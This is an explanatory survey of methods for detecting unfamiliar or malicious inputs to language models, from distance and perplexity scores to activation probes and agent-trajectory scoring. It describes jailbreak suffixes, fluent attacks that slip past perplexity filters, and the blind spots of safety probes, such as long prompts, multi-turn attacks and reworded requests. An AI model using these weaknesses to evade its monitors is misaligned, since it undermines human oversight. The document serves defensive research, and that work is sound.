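Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. A detector can use it to find the reference text most similar to an input and flag the input if that similarity is low. The vectors (1, 0) and (4, 0) have a cosine similarity of 1, so the score can't detect a change that only makes a vector longer.

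In *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023) tested cosine and Mahalanobis scores on the original LLaMA models, which had 7 to 65 billion parameters. They used the last token's vector and at first did no fine-tuning. With film reviews or newsgroup posts as the reference set, both scores detected texts from other datasets with AUROCs of at least 0.99 at every model size. This was an easy test, because the datasets also differed in length and format.

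A harder test used half the banking intents from Larson and colleagues' dataset as the reference set and the other half as new requests. The smallest model had AUROCs of about 0.89 with cosine similarity and 0.90 with Mahalanobis distance. The largest had 0.96 and 0.95. With a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar requests, the cosine score also accepted 59% of new requests on the smallest model and 20% on the largest.

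Liu and colleagues conclude that cosine similarity is the better detector for large models. They attribute this to how these models' vectors spread fairly evenly in all directions, while those of older models such as BERT cluster in a narrow cone. Without fine-tuning, however, the AUROCs of the two scores never differed by more than about 0.02.

The gap was much larger in one of their tests, which fine-tuned the model on a single labelled example per class. Cosine similarity had an AUROC of 0.95, while Mahalanobis distance had 0.50, which is chance. A covariance matrix based on so few examples would explain the failure. Cosine similarity is therefore the safer starting point when the reference set is small.

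### Learning which tokens to weigh

Hofmann and colleagues' own method, AP-OOD, keeps the idea of Mahalanobis distance but replaces the plain average over tokens. It starts from the fact that a Mahalanobis distance is a sum of squared differences along a set of directions **w**ⱼ. For each direction, AP-OOD computes a separate weighted average of the token vectors **z**ₛ, with weights

*a*ₛⱼ = exp(β **w**ⱼ·**z**ₛ) / Σₜ exp(β **w**ⱼ·**z**ₜ)

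A token gets more weight if its vector points in the same direction as **w**ⱼ. The constant β controls the strength of this effect. When β is zero, all tokens count equally, and if there are also as many directions as coordinates, the method reduces to ordinary Mahalanobis distance. AP-OOD pools all the tokens of the reference set in the same way and compares the two results along each direction.

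The two-token example shows why this can help. With the direction (1, 1) and β set to 1, the token at (1, 1) in a familiar text gets 98% of the weight and the token at (−1, −1) gets 2%, so the weighted average has a value of about 1.93 along that direction. The reference set has the same value. In an unfamiliar text, both tokens have a value of zero along that direction, and so does their weighted average. The squared difference from the reference set is 0 for the familiar text and about 3.7 for the unfamiliar one, even though the two texts have the same plain average.

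AP-OOD can learn its directions from the reference texts alone. Training reduces the distances of those texts, with a penalty that stops the directions from shrinking to zero. If a team has examples of other text, training can also increase the distances of those examples.

Hofmann and colleagues tested the method on the BBC summarisation model, with 100,000 reference examples and no examples of other text. They set thresholds that let 95% of BBC articles through and counted how many new texts also passed. Mahalanobis distance on averaged input vectors let through a mean of 39.7% across the four collections, compared with 4.7% for AP-OOD. On CNN and Daily Mail articles, the share fell from 92% to 13%. The abstract gives a smaller improvement, from 27.8% to 4.7%, because it compares AP-OOD with Deep SVDD, the strongest older method on this test. Deep SVDD trains a network to map familiar data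 close to a single point.

AP-OOD's gains on translation were modest. It let through 75.3% of the new sentences, compared with 80.5% for Mahalanobis distance on inputs. The gains may be small because the inputs are single sentences, so averaging blurs fewer tokens together.

The paper's results also suggest some caution about the earlier numbers. On generated summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, Hofmann and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.63 for plain Mahalanobis distance, whereas Ren and colleagues had reported 0.94. The gap may arise because Ren and colleagues fitted their Gaussian to human-written summaries, while Hofmann and colleagues describe using vectors from summaries the model generated. If so, the choice of reference set mattered more than most changes to the scoring formula.

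AP-OOD also worked on Pythia-160M, a small model that generates text the same way Llama does. Hofmann and colleagues leave large language models to future work, partly because unfamiliar examples are hard to find when the training data covers so much.

### Predicting errors instead of novelty

A detector might be useful without a clear definition of novelty if its scores predicted bad output. Ren and colleagues asked people to rate 400 summaries from four collections on a scale of 1 to 5. Across all the summaries, higher relative distances went with lower ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.385 (1 would be perfect agreement). Among the summaries of BBC articles, the correlation was only 0.053. The distance helped to identify collections that the model summarised badly, but was almost no help in identifying which familiar articles it had got wrong.

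Darrin and colleagues found that removing unfamiliar inputs can lower the average quality of translations. They measured quality with BLEU, which scores a translation's overlap with human translations from 0 to 100. When the unfamiliar sentences differed only in subject, a Mahalanobis filter removed 63% of them and 20% of the familiar sentences, and average BLEU fell from 46.2 to 45.4. When the unfamiliar sentences were in a different language, a similar filter raised average BLEU from 50.1 to 55.3. The models translated unfamiliar subjects almost as well as familiar ones, but usually failed on a different language.

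A more direct approach is to adapt OOD methods to predict errors. *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Pourreza and colleagues, 2026) treats each choice of the next token as a classification. A model's output layer has one weight vector for every token in its vocabulary, and the tokens whose vectors best match the current hidden state get the highest probabilities. The paper adapts two scores from image classifiers. One measures how closely the hidden state matches the weight vector of the most probable token, and the other measures how far the hidden state would have to move before a different token became the most probable. The detector averages either score over the whole answer, and a low average suggests that the answer is wrong.

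The first of these scores requires the average hidden state of the training data, which outsiders usually can't compute. Liu and colleagues replace it with a point calculated from the output layer alone, where the model's output is as close as possible to uniform across tokens. On commonsense questions, this substitute gave an AUROC of 0.66 for Llama 3.2 3B, compared with 0.63 for an average over the dataset's own training questions. The second score reached 0.69 on the same questions and 0.76 on each of two sets of mathematics problems. It added less than one millisecond to the roughly 32 milliseconds the model took per token.

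These scores predict whether an answer is wrong, not whether the input is novel. The positive cases are wrong answers, and the negative cases are right answers to questions from the same dataset. The final version doesn't compare the input with any reference set.

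## Measuring surprise with perplexity

Detectors can also use a model's next-token probabilities, without needing its hidden states. The detector runs a text through the model and records the probability the model gave to each actual next token. Perplexity combines these probabilities into one OOD score, which is higher when the model predicts the text poorly.

The surprise of a token is the negative natural logarithm of its probability, in units called nats. A token with a probability of 0.5 costs 0.7 nats, and one with a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6. Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprise over the *T* tokens of a text:

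PPL(*x*) = exp(−(1/*T*) Σₜ log p(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁))

A perplexity of *k* means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among *k* equally likely tokens (*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, 2026). Perplexity is based on the average log-likelihood per token, which reduces the advantage that short texts have when a detector uses the likelihood of the whole text.

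### Choosing the scoring model

If the pretrained model computes the score, the reference set is in effect its pretraining corpus. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) tested this with OLMo, a family of models whose pretraining corpus is public. The perplexity of a statement correlated strongly with how often its short word sequences occur in the corpus. A deployed model has also been post-trained, so its score reflects both pretraining and post-training data.

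A model fine-tuned on the reference set gives a score that is specific to that set. Feng and colleagues fine-tune a pretrained model to predict whole safe conversations, including the user's messages. Such a model keeps much of what it learned in pretraining, so it may predict fluent text on a new subject fairly well.

The reference set can be very narrow. *Beyond Heavy Log Curation* (2026) looks for cyberattacks using a model trained on normal system logs. It computes the perplexity of each log entry given earlier entries, so an ordinary entry can have high perplexity if it appears at an unusual point in the log.

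A threshold chosen for one model may not suit the next version. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) followed a model through training. On familiar data, perplexity fell as performance rose, with a correlation of −0.94, but on out-of-distribution data the most accurate version had one of the highest perplexities. The paper links this to the model's rising confidence.

High perplexity is weak evidence that a model will handle an input badly, because perplexity can rise even as accuracy improves. Suppose one version of a model predicts 80% of tokens correctly, giving the true token a probability of 0.6 when it is right and 0.3 when it is wrong. Its perplexity is 1.9. A later version predicts 90% correctly, giving the true token a probability of 0.99 when it is right and 0.0001 when it is wrong. It makes half as many mistakes, but its perplexity is 2.5 because it gives the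 true token such a low probability when it is wrong.

### Changes of style and changes of substance

Arora and colleagues compared perplexity with classifier confidence on 14 pairs of familiar and new datasets. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, on the familiar texts to compute perplexity. For confidence, they fine-tuned RoBERTa as a classifier and used the probability of its most likely class.

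Perplexity did better on 11 of the 12 pairs that mainly had a background shift. Its AUROC across all 12 averaged 0.88, compared with 0.67 for confidence. For example, it separated short film reviews from reviews of local businesses with an AUROC of 0.99, compared with 0.58 for confidence. Confidence did better on both pairs with a semantic shift. When the familiar texts covered five news topics and the new ones covered 36 others, perplexity scored 0.60 and confidence scored 0.79.

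Arora and colleagues explain that a classifier's confidence depends mainly on features related to the label, while perplexity depends on everything in the text. A new topic may change only a few words in an otherwise familiar style, so it has little effect on perplexity, which averages over all the words.

The result comes from only two semantic pairs, and confidence scored low partly because the film-review classifier had good reason to be confident on the business reviews, where it was slightly more accurate (94.4%) than on film reviews (93.8%). The result is still a concern for chat assistants, which cannot use this kind of confidence score because they have no fixed list of classes. Perplexity is likely to respond more strongly to an unusual writing style than to a failed tool call.

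### Dilution in long texts

Averaging also hides short unusual passages. For example, a text might contain ten odd tokens with a surprisal of 6 nats each, among ordinary tokens that average 2 nats.

| Text scored | Average surprise | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 2.00 | 7.4 |
| 2,000 tokens, ten of them odd | 2.02 | 7.5 |
| 200 tokens, ten of them odd | 2.20 | 9.0 |
| Only the ten odd tokens | 6.00 | 403 |

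A detector can pick out these differences only if they are large compared with the variation among ordinary texts. Suppose the surprise of individual tokens has a standard deviation of 2.5 nats and tokens vary independently. The ten odd tokens then raise the average surprise of a 200-token text by about 1.1 standard deviations of that average, which is easy to miss. In a 2,000-token text, the increase is only 0.4 standard deviations. In a window that contains just the odd passage, the increase is 5 standard deviations.

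One remedy is to compute perplexity over short windows and use the highest value. If the windows don't overlap, an odd passage may be split evenly between two of them, and each then has a perplexity of only about 55. Overlapping windows avoid this but produce more scores to check.

Every window is another chance for a false alarm, since a surname, a part number or a line of code can easily make a ten-token window improbable. If 0.1% of ordinary windows exceed the threshold, and windows vary independently, a 200-token text with 20 windows triggers a false alarm 2% of the time, and a 2,000-token text with 200 windows does so 18% of the time. Keeping the rate for the longer text at 1% would require a threshold that only 0.005% of ordinary windows exceed.

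Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, measured how often perplexity filters flag ordinary instructions, using five chat models. On average, a filter on the whole prompt flagged 6.3% of the instructions, and a filter with 10-token windows flagged 8.9%. Windowing raised the rate from 5.7% to 16.2% for Guanaco but lowered it from 4.4% to 2.5% for ChatGLM. Each filter had its own threshold, set at the highest perplexity it measured on a set of plainly worded harmful requests, so windowing alone does not explain the differences.

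*Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* avoids fixed windows by judging each token from its probability and its context.

### The filters of 2023

Jain and colleagues built their filters to catch a new kind of attack. Other researchers had used an optimiser to generate near-gibberish strings that made chat models comply with harmful requests. Both filters caught almost all of these strings because they were so unlike ordinary writing. Jain and colleagues still called the approach "heavy-handed", because rejecting up to one in ten ordinary requests would be unacceptable. They suggested sending flagged prompts to other defences instead of rejecting them.

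*Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity* (Alon and Kamfonas, 2023) used GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of about 1,400 machine-generated attacks and 175,000 ordinary prompts. Nearly 90% of the attacks scored above 1,000, but some ordinary prompts scored ten times higher than attacks. Many of these prompts were single words or short phrases, especially ones containing code, mathematics, misspellings or languages other than English. Short prompts can score high partly because the first tokens of a text have little context to make them predictable.

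The attacks were long, so Alon and Kamfonas trained a classifier on both perplexity and length. It caught 355 of the 359 machine-generated attacks in the test set. Its F2 score, which combines precision and recall but gives recall more weight, was 94.2%, compared with 87.2% for a perplexity threshold of 1,000. However, it caught none of the 23 human-written attacks, because their perplexity was similar to that of ordinary text.

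Jain and colleagues found that the optimisers of the time struggled to produce strings that were both fluent and effective. That limitation gave no protection against attacks that were fluent from the start. The survey *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (2024) notes growing interest in attacks with low perplexity, which perplexity filters are less likely to detect. These filters are therefore better understood as a check for garbled text than as a general defence against misuse.

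### Unfamiliar text with low perplexity

Low perplexity doesn't prove that a text resembles the reference set. Suppose someone writes 100 tokens with a surprisal of 2 nats each and then pastes the same passage again. The copy is easy to predict, so its surprisal might average only 0.1 nats per token. The repetition lowers the perplexity of the whole text from 7.4 to 2.9, even if no text in the reference set repeats a passage.

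Arora and colleagues found this problem in tests where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another. One set of new examples repeated the phrase "and true is true" five times. Perplexity had an AUROC of 0.20 on these, far below chance, which means it usually rated them as more familiar than the reference texts. On examples built from pairs of opposite words, where the two sentences were nearly identical, the AUROC was 0.05.

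The differences were easy to detect given examples of the new texts, which a real detector doesn't have in advance. A simple classifier based on word counts, trained on such examples, had an AUROC of at least 0.97 in both cases.

### Typicality tests

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, suggest flagging inputs that are too probable as well as too improbable. They wanted to explain why an image model trained on photographs of animals and vehicles gave a higher likelihood to pictures of house numbers than to animals and vehicles, although it never generated pictures of house numbers.

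This can happen with a biased coin. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the single most probable sequence of 100 flips is all heads, but its probability is only about 0.00003. Each sequence with around ten tails is less probable, but there are so many of them that together they are far more likely. These sequences make up the typical set, the outcomes whose average surprise is close to the expected value. The average surprise is about 0.33 nats per flip for a typical sequence, compared with 0.11 for all heads.

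The same applies to the Mahalanobis distance. A vector exactly at the mean has a distance of zero, so it appears perfectly familiar. But if the vectors of familiar texts follow a Gaussian distribution with thousands of dimensions, almost none of them are near the mean.

Adapted to text, the typicality test has three steps:

1. Compute the average surprise per token, *H*, over the reference set.
2. Measure how far held-out familiar texts stray from *H*, and choose a margin ε that covers most of them, such as 99%.
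3. Flag a new text if its average surprise is below *H* − ε or above *H* + ε.

With *H* = 2 and ε = 0.5, the test accepts perplexities between 4.5 and 12.2 and would flag the pasted message, which has a perplexity of 2.9. Perplexity varies more among short texts than long ones, so the margin ε should depend on length.

The test can't detect unfamiliar text whose average surprise is normal. Nalisnick and colleagues note that this becomes more likely as the model's entropy, or expected surprise, increases, because the typical set grows with it. That is a drawback for an open-ended assistant with a varied reference set. The test detected several of the difficult image datasets, but its results on the same pair of datasets differed drastically between types of model.

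### Likelihood ratios

Zhang and colleagues instead handle easy text with a likelihood ratio, which compares a fine-tuned model with the pretrained model it came from. Both models predict repetitive text well, so much of the effect of repetition cancels. The logarithm of the ratio, divided by the number of tokens, is the fine-tuned model's average surprise minus the pretrained model's. The invented figures below show how the scores can disagree for a bank's assistant.

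| Text | Surprise, pretrained | Surprise, fine-tuned | Perplexity, fine-tuned | Log ratio per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bank conversation | 2.6 | 2.0 | 7.4 | −0.6 |
| New kind of request in plain English | 2.0 | 2.1 | 8.2 | +0.1 |
| One phrase repeated many times | 0.6 | 0.7 | 2.0 | +0.1 |
| Message full of deliberate misspellings | 6.8 | 6.3 | 545 | −0.5 |

A perplexity threshold of 12 flags only the misspelled message. The typicality test also flags the repeated phrase. A ratio threshold of −0.3 flags the new request and the repeated phrase but misses the misspelled message, because both models predict it badly.

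Zhang and colleagues' results on spam follow this pattern. When they fine-tuned Llama 2 on legitimate emails from the energy company Enron, the ratio identified spam with an AUROC of 0.99, compared with 0.72 for likelihood alone. On the misspelled text messages, where likelihood alone did better, a larger model lowered the ratio's AUROC from 0.87 to 0.81. Replacing the pretrained model with one fine-tuned on spam raised the ratio's AUROC to almost 1.00, but this requires examples of the spam that the detector is meant to find.

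The method is also weak on short questions, because they contain few tokens to compare. Zhang and colleagues therefore let the fine-tuned model answer first and scored the answer too. When asked whether the United States has nuclear power plants, a model fine-tuned for mathematics calculated the percentage of states that have them and concluded, "The answer is: 30". An answer like this can reveal that a question is out-of-distribution even when the question looks ordinary.

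They tested this with the mathematics model and a legal one, and measured how well each score separated general questions from questions in the model's own field. The AUROCs were:

| Model and new questions | Question alone | Answer alone | Answer given the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics; questions about Wikipedia passages | 0.21 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Mathematics; yes/no questions | 0.13 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
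| Mathematics; everyday physical tasks | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Law; questions about Wikipedia passages | 0.25 | 0.91 | 0.39 |
| Law; yes/no questions | 0.39 | 0.89 | 0.13 |
| Law; everyday physical tasks | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.00 |

Zhang and colleagues prefer scoring the answer alone, a method that stayed above chance every time. Scoring the answer given the question worked best for the mathematics model but failed badly for the legal one, so a good result in one field doesn't reliably predict a good result in another. Scoring the answer also delays any warning until the model has written it.

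### Perplexity and human judgements of novelty

Perplexity measures how predictable a text's wording is, which may not be what people mean when they call a text new. Recent research on scientific ideas has produced conflicting results about how closely perplexity is related to human judgments of novelty.

*Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact* (2025) argues that perplexity captures how surprising a scientific claim is. It covers more than two million research papers that appeared just after the training cut-offs of five open models, so the models could not have memorised them. As evidence, it reports that rewording a statement usually changed its perplexity by less than half a standard deviation, so the score did not depend only on word choice.

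*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) used perplexity to measure the novelty of ideas generated in response to a context or puzzle, but mean perplexity had little to no correlation with human judgements of their novelty. The two papers study different material, so both results could be correct. A score that finds broad patterns across millions of published papers may be little use for ranking a few answers to the same question.

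## Training probes on activations

Distance and perplexity scores measure how unfamiliar a text is. A developer who has examples of what they want to detect can instead train a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's hidden states as input. Most probes for language models are trained to detect something specific, such as harmful requests.

### A linear probe

The developer collects prompts and labels each one, for example 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. The model reads every prompt, and the developer saves the hidden states **x**₁, …, **x**ₙ of its *n* tokens at one layer. A linear probe turns them into a score between 0 and 1:

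*p* = σ(*b* + (1/*n*) Σⱼ **w**·**x**ⱼ), where σ(*u*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ)

Training sets only the vector **w** and the constant *b*, a total of 4,097 numbers for Llama 3.1 8B, and leaves the language model unchanged. Each harmful prompt adds −log *p* to the training loss, and each harmless one adds −log(1 − *p*). A score of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss if the prompt is harmful and 2.3 if it is harmless. Training adjusts **w** and *b* in small steps to reduce the total loss.

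Probes need little extra compute to run because the model computes its hidden states anyway. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) estimates that its probe needs about 16,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate monitor with 8 billion parameters would need about 16 billion, a million times as many. The estimate leaves out the compute used for training and assumes access to the running model's hidden states.

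### Labels instead of a reference set

Unlike a distance score, which needs only reference data, a probe also needs examples of the inputs it should detect. These examples let the probe learn the one direction in the hidden states that separates the two labels, whereas a Mahalanobis distance sums over thousands of directions that may be irrelevant.

The drawback is that a probe doesn't measure how different a prompt is from the training data. Suppose the hidden states have two coordinates, **w** is (1, 0) and *b* is 0. A prompt whose average vector is (−2, 0) gets a score of 0.12. So does a prompt at (−2, 50), even if no training example is near it. The probe labels both harmless with the same confidence, although the training data supports that label only for the first.

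A probe can fail on unfamiliar input without warning. A probe trained on harmful requests, for example, has no basis for classifying a transcript in which an assistant reports success after a failed call to a playlist tool.

### Accuracy that did not transfer

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested how badly probes can fail. They trained probes to separate malicious from harmless prompts on seven models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families, with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Each probe was a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two groups by the widest possible gap, and its input was the last token's vector in the final layer.

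Accuracy was above 98% when the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts. A harder test used prompts from three datasets that were not used in training. For this test, the harmless training prompts came from Alpaca, a dataset of instructions, and the malicious ones came from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. The ranges below cover the seven models.

| Malicious training set | Accuracy, same sources | Dolly (all harmless) | HarmBench (all malicious) | AdvBench (all malicious) |
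|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTailsEval | 99.2–100% | 79.2–87.6% | 10.5–30.5% | 12.1–43.4% |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 98.8–99.4% | 89.0–95.2% | 0–7.5% | 0.4–15.2% |

The paper describes these falls as 15 to 99 percentage points, which doesn't quite match its table. There, accuracy falls by only 4 to 21 points on Dolly but by 56 to 99 points on the two malicious collections.

Accuracy is hard to interpret when a test set has only one class. On HarmBench it is recall, and on Dolly it is one minus the false positive rate. Suppose a probe scores every harmful prompt 0.3 and every harmless one 0.1, and flags anything above 0.5. Its accuracy on the harmful set is zero, yet its AUROC is 1.0, and lowering the threshold to 0.2 would make it classify every prompt correctly. Wang and colleagues report no AUROC for these tests.

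Their figures show that the threshold is only part of the problem. In nine of the 14 combinations of model and training set, the probe flagged a larger share of Dolly's harmless prompts than of HarmBench's malicious ones, which is worse than flagging prompts at random at the same false positive rate.

The training data probably contributed. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while Alpaca, the only source of harmless examples, consists mostly of instructions. A probe could separate the two by learning to label questions as malicious and instructions as harmless. It would then classify most of AdvBench, which consists of harmful instructions, as harmless. The test shows that probes trained this way can fail, but it is weaker evidence about what a probe could learn from better-matched examples.

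### What the probes had learned

Several follow-up experiments support this explanation. Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to make malicious prompts harmless while keeping their grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes on three of the models had labelled at least 98.6% of the original test prompts correctly, but they labelled only 8% to 37% of the rewritten prompts correctly and still flagged most of them as malicious.

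GPT-4o then paraphrased the harmless versions of AdvBench and HarmBench to remove their typical phrasing. The probes' accuracy rose from 21–37% to 83–100%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes relied on the phrasing of instructions. However, the first rewriting prompt asked for similar-sounding substitutes and gave "lauder clothes" as a replacement for "launder money". Some of the harmless versions were probably strange English, so paraphrasing may have fixed the odd wording as well as removing the typical phrasing.

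Individual words also affected the probes. They raised false alarms on 40% to 80% of harmless requests with alarming vocabulary, such as "How to kill a Python process". A naive Bayes classifier, which uses only counts of words and short phrases, also did well when training and test prompts came from the same datasets, with accuracy between 84% and 100% and usually above 95%. This doesn't prove that the probes used the same clues, but it shows that testing on prompts from the training datasets can't rule that out.

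Changing the layer helped little. With BeaverTailsEval as the malicious training set, accuracy on AdvBench stayed between 23% and 46% whether the probe used activations from the first, middle or last layer. When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether prompts were safe, the models labelled at least 96.5% of each collection correctly, so they could make the distinction that the probes had not learned.

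### Matched training examples

McKenzie and colleagues tried to remove such shortcuts from the training data. Their probe is meant to detect "high-stakes" conversations, whose text suggests the interaction could lead to significant harm. They had GPT-4o write about 8,000 training examples in pairs that were as similar as possible apart from the stakes. In one pair of anxious questions of similar length, a resident asks how a coastal town can stop a chemical plant from dumping waste, and a teacher asks how to revive interest in a school composting project.

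The examples cover four languages and several tones, lengths and formats. The researchers removed examples with the most obvious giveaway words, but some clues remained, since a word-count classifier was still 88.9% accurate on the training data.

The researchers tested the probe on six outside datasets, including medical records, tool-use dialogues and harmful requests. They used separate development examples from four of these while designing the probe and held out the other two completely. The main version was an attention probe, which learns one vector to score tokens and another to weight them. On Llama 3.3 70B, it had an average AUROC of 0.916. A classifier based on word statistics did far worse on the same datasets, so the probe had learned more than vocabulary.

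The probe looks less impressive at a strict threshold than its AUROC suggests. At a false positive rate of 1%, it caught 43% of high-stakes conversations, compared with 55% for the best language model monitor. The probe beat every monitor except the largest on one held-out dataset, a set of multilingual harmful requests, but did worse than almost all of them on the other, which was about mental health. McKenzie and colleagues say they don't know why it did worse on that one.

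Single words could still mislead the probe. It rated a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes until the researchers deleted "emergency". The test was also somewhat easy, because GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test data, and the researchers dropped cases that it rated ambiguous.

Adding 32 labelled examples from a test dataset's development portion improved the results considerably, and with more examples the probe outperformed the best language model monitor. A probe's new examples must cover both labels, whereas harmless Swahili conversations alone were enough to fix Feng and colleagues' distance detector.

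### From short prompts to long ones

A probe can also fail because prompts get longer. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, using hidden states from the middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. None of the 3,175 listed training examples came from the long-prompt datasets. The tests included attack requests placed before, after or inside large amounts of code. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

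| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention probe on 10-token windows, highest window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe, long prompts added to training | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
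| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a separate monitor | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

Averaging probe scores over a whole prompt dilutes the signal from a short request, as it does with perplexity, because 100 tokens make up only about 0.01% of a 900,000-token prompt. Taking the highest moving average prevents this but causes more false alarms. The windowed version computes a weighted average within every 10-token window and keeps the highest, which mostly avoids both the dilution and the extra false alarms.

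Kramár and colleagues chose the thresholds on a separate set of short prompts, weighting the false alarm rate on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as the share of attacks missed. All the detectors in the table flagged about 1% or less of short, ordinary prompts, so the low miss rates on long attacks don't come from a threshold that flags everything.

Most of the improvement came from changing how the probe combines tokens. Adding long prompts to the training data worked about as well, but took 22 times as much compute to train. The comparison may be unfair to linear probes in general because the training settings suited larger probes, although better settings would not remove the dilution. On a set of public classification tasks, the paper's linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.81, while an ordinary logistic regression, which has the same form, reached 0.94.

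Handling differences in length did not solve other kinds of distribution shift. The windowed probe still missed 26% of attacks that built up over several turns, perhaps partly because only 41 training examples were of this type. These methods also offer little protection against people who rewrite their requests to avoid detection.

### Asking the model to classify first

Language models can often recognise a malicious prompt when asked, so a probe may work better if it reads the hidden states after such a question. David and Fomin (2026), of the security company Zenity, tested this in *Prompted to Discriminate*. After the user's message, their system adds a short instruction telling the model to begin its response by labelling the input "malicious" or "benign". The probe reads the vector of the instruction's last token, and the system then discards the instruction so that it doesn't affect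 the reply to the user.

The evaluation used 13 public benchmarks and three models. Each test held out one benchmark, trained the probe on the others, and compared the held-out malicious prompts with a shared pool of harmless ones. The table below averages results over the nine benchmarks that contain malicious prompts. Each cell gives the AUROC, followed by recall at a 1% false positive rate.

| Model | No added instruction | Labels "A" and "B" | Labels "malicious" and "benign" |
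|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.90; 31% | 0.93; 22% | 0.94; 51% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.92; 18% | 0.94; 35% | 0.95; 42% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.94; 30% | 0.95; 34% | 0.95; 35% |

For Llama, meaningless labels improved AUROC almost as much as meaningful ones. But they lowered recall at the strict threshold, while meaningful labels raised it to 51%.

The results for Gemma suggest that an instruction can help by making the direction from harmless to malicious prompts more similar across sources of attacks. David and Fomin computed this direction separately for each source. Without an added instruction, the directions were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of 0.18, so a probe that had learned one source's direction worked poorly on other sources. With a classification instruction, the similarity rose to 0.90. Part of the benefit doesn't depend on classification, since just telling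 Gemma to read the message carefully raised average recall by about 17 percentage points on the benchmarks tested.

Even without the instruction, these probes transferred better to AdvBench than Wang and colleagues' probes. On Llama 3.1 8B, Wang and colleagues' two probes caught 15% and 42% of AdvBench prompts while flagging 6% and 14% of Dolly prompts. David and Fomin's probe caught 78% with a false positive rate of 1%. Its training data came from a much wider range of sources, including other collections of harmful requests, which is a likely reason for the difference. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) similarly found that, for a probe on agent runs, larger training sets narrowed the gap between familiar and held-out settings.

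The contrast is smaller on HarmBench, where David and Fomin's Llama probe had an AUROC of 0.81 but caught only 24% of the malicious prompts at a 1% false positive rate. On one prompt-injection benchmark, the instruction hurt detection, cutting Qwen's recall from 14.9% to 0.5%. The benchmarks consist of chat prompts, so the benefit for long tool transcripts is unknown.

### Checks for a probe builder

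Probes should be tested on whole sources that were held out of training. A random split puts the same authors, templates and topics in both the training and test sets, so a probe can score 98% and then miss nearly all of HarmBench. *When Benchmarks Lie* (David and Fomin, 2026) found that the AUROC of malicious-prompt classifiers was 8 to 16 points lower on held-out datasets than in ordinary cross-validation. The held-out source should also play no part in choosing the layer, probe type or threshold.

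Harmful and harmless training examples should be similar in surface form. If the harmful examples are questions, the harmless ones should include questions of similar length, tone and language, some of them with alarming words. A classifier trained on word counts is a useful comparison. If it does as well as the probe on a held-out source, the hidden states may be adding little.

**A probe evaluation should report recall at a fixed false positive rate.** The threshold should be chosen on separate data, and the evaluation should include the actual false positive rate on each harmless source, because a threshold that flags 1% of one source may flag 15% of another. The harmless test set must be large enough to measure the chosen rate. One of McKenzie and colleagues' test sets has 86 conversations, and only half are low-stakes, so 1% of the low-stakes conversations is less than one conversation.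 With 2,000 harmless prompts, 1% is 20 false alarms, which is enough for a rough estimate.

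## Scoring agent transcripts step by step

A prompt is complete before a detector scores it, but a trajectory grows while the agent works, and the agent's actions affect its later inputs. For example, an agent that opens the wrong folder then reads that folder's contents. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, see this as the main difference from image classification, where the model doesn't influence its inputs. Trajectories also vary in length, so a threshold that suits five-step runs may not suit 200-step runs.

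### Ordinary steps in an abnormal order

Suppose an agent's job is to move last year's reports into an archive. In the reference runs, it takes five steps:

1. List the files in the reports folder.
2. Copy the reports to the archive.
3. Compare the copies with the originals.
4. Delete the originals.
5. Tell the user that the job is done.

In a new run, the agent deletes the originals first and compares afterwards. If a copy is corrupt, the agent discovers this only after the original is gone. Every command also appears in the reference runs, so a detector that scores each command separately finds nothing unusual. Averaging the commands' vectors doesn't help either, because an average ignores order.

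A score can detect the swap if it depends on the earlier steps. One simple method counts how often each command follows another. If a deletion came directly after the copying step in 5 of 1,000 reference runs, its surprise is −log 0.005, or 5.3 nats. A comparison came next in the other 995 runs, so its surprise is almost zero. The method would also flag harmless changes of order, such as listing two folders in an unusual sequence.

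### Steps, windows and whole runs

A detector can score single steps, windows of several steps or the whole run.

| Unit | Suited to detecting | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Step | Malformed commands, unfamiliar tools, unexpected error messages | Loops and steps in the wrong order |
| Window | Short loops, swapped steps, a gradual change in behaviour | Patterns longer than the window |
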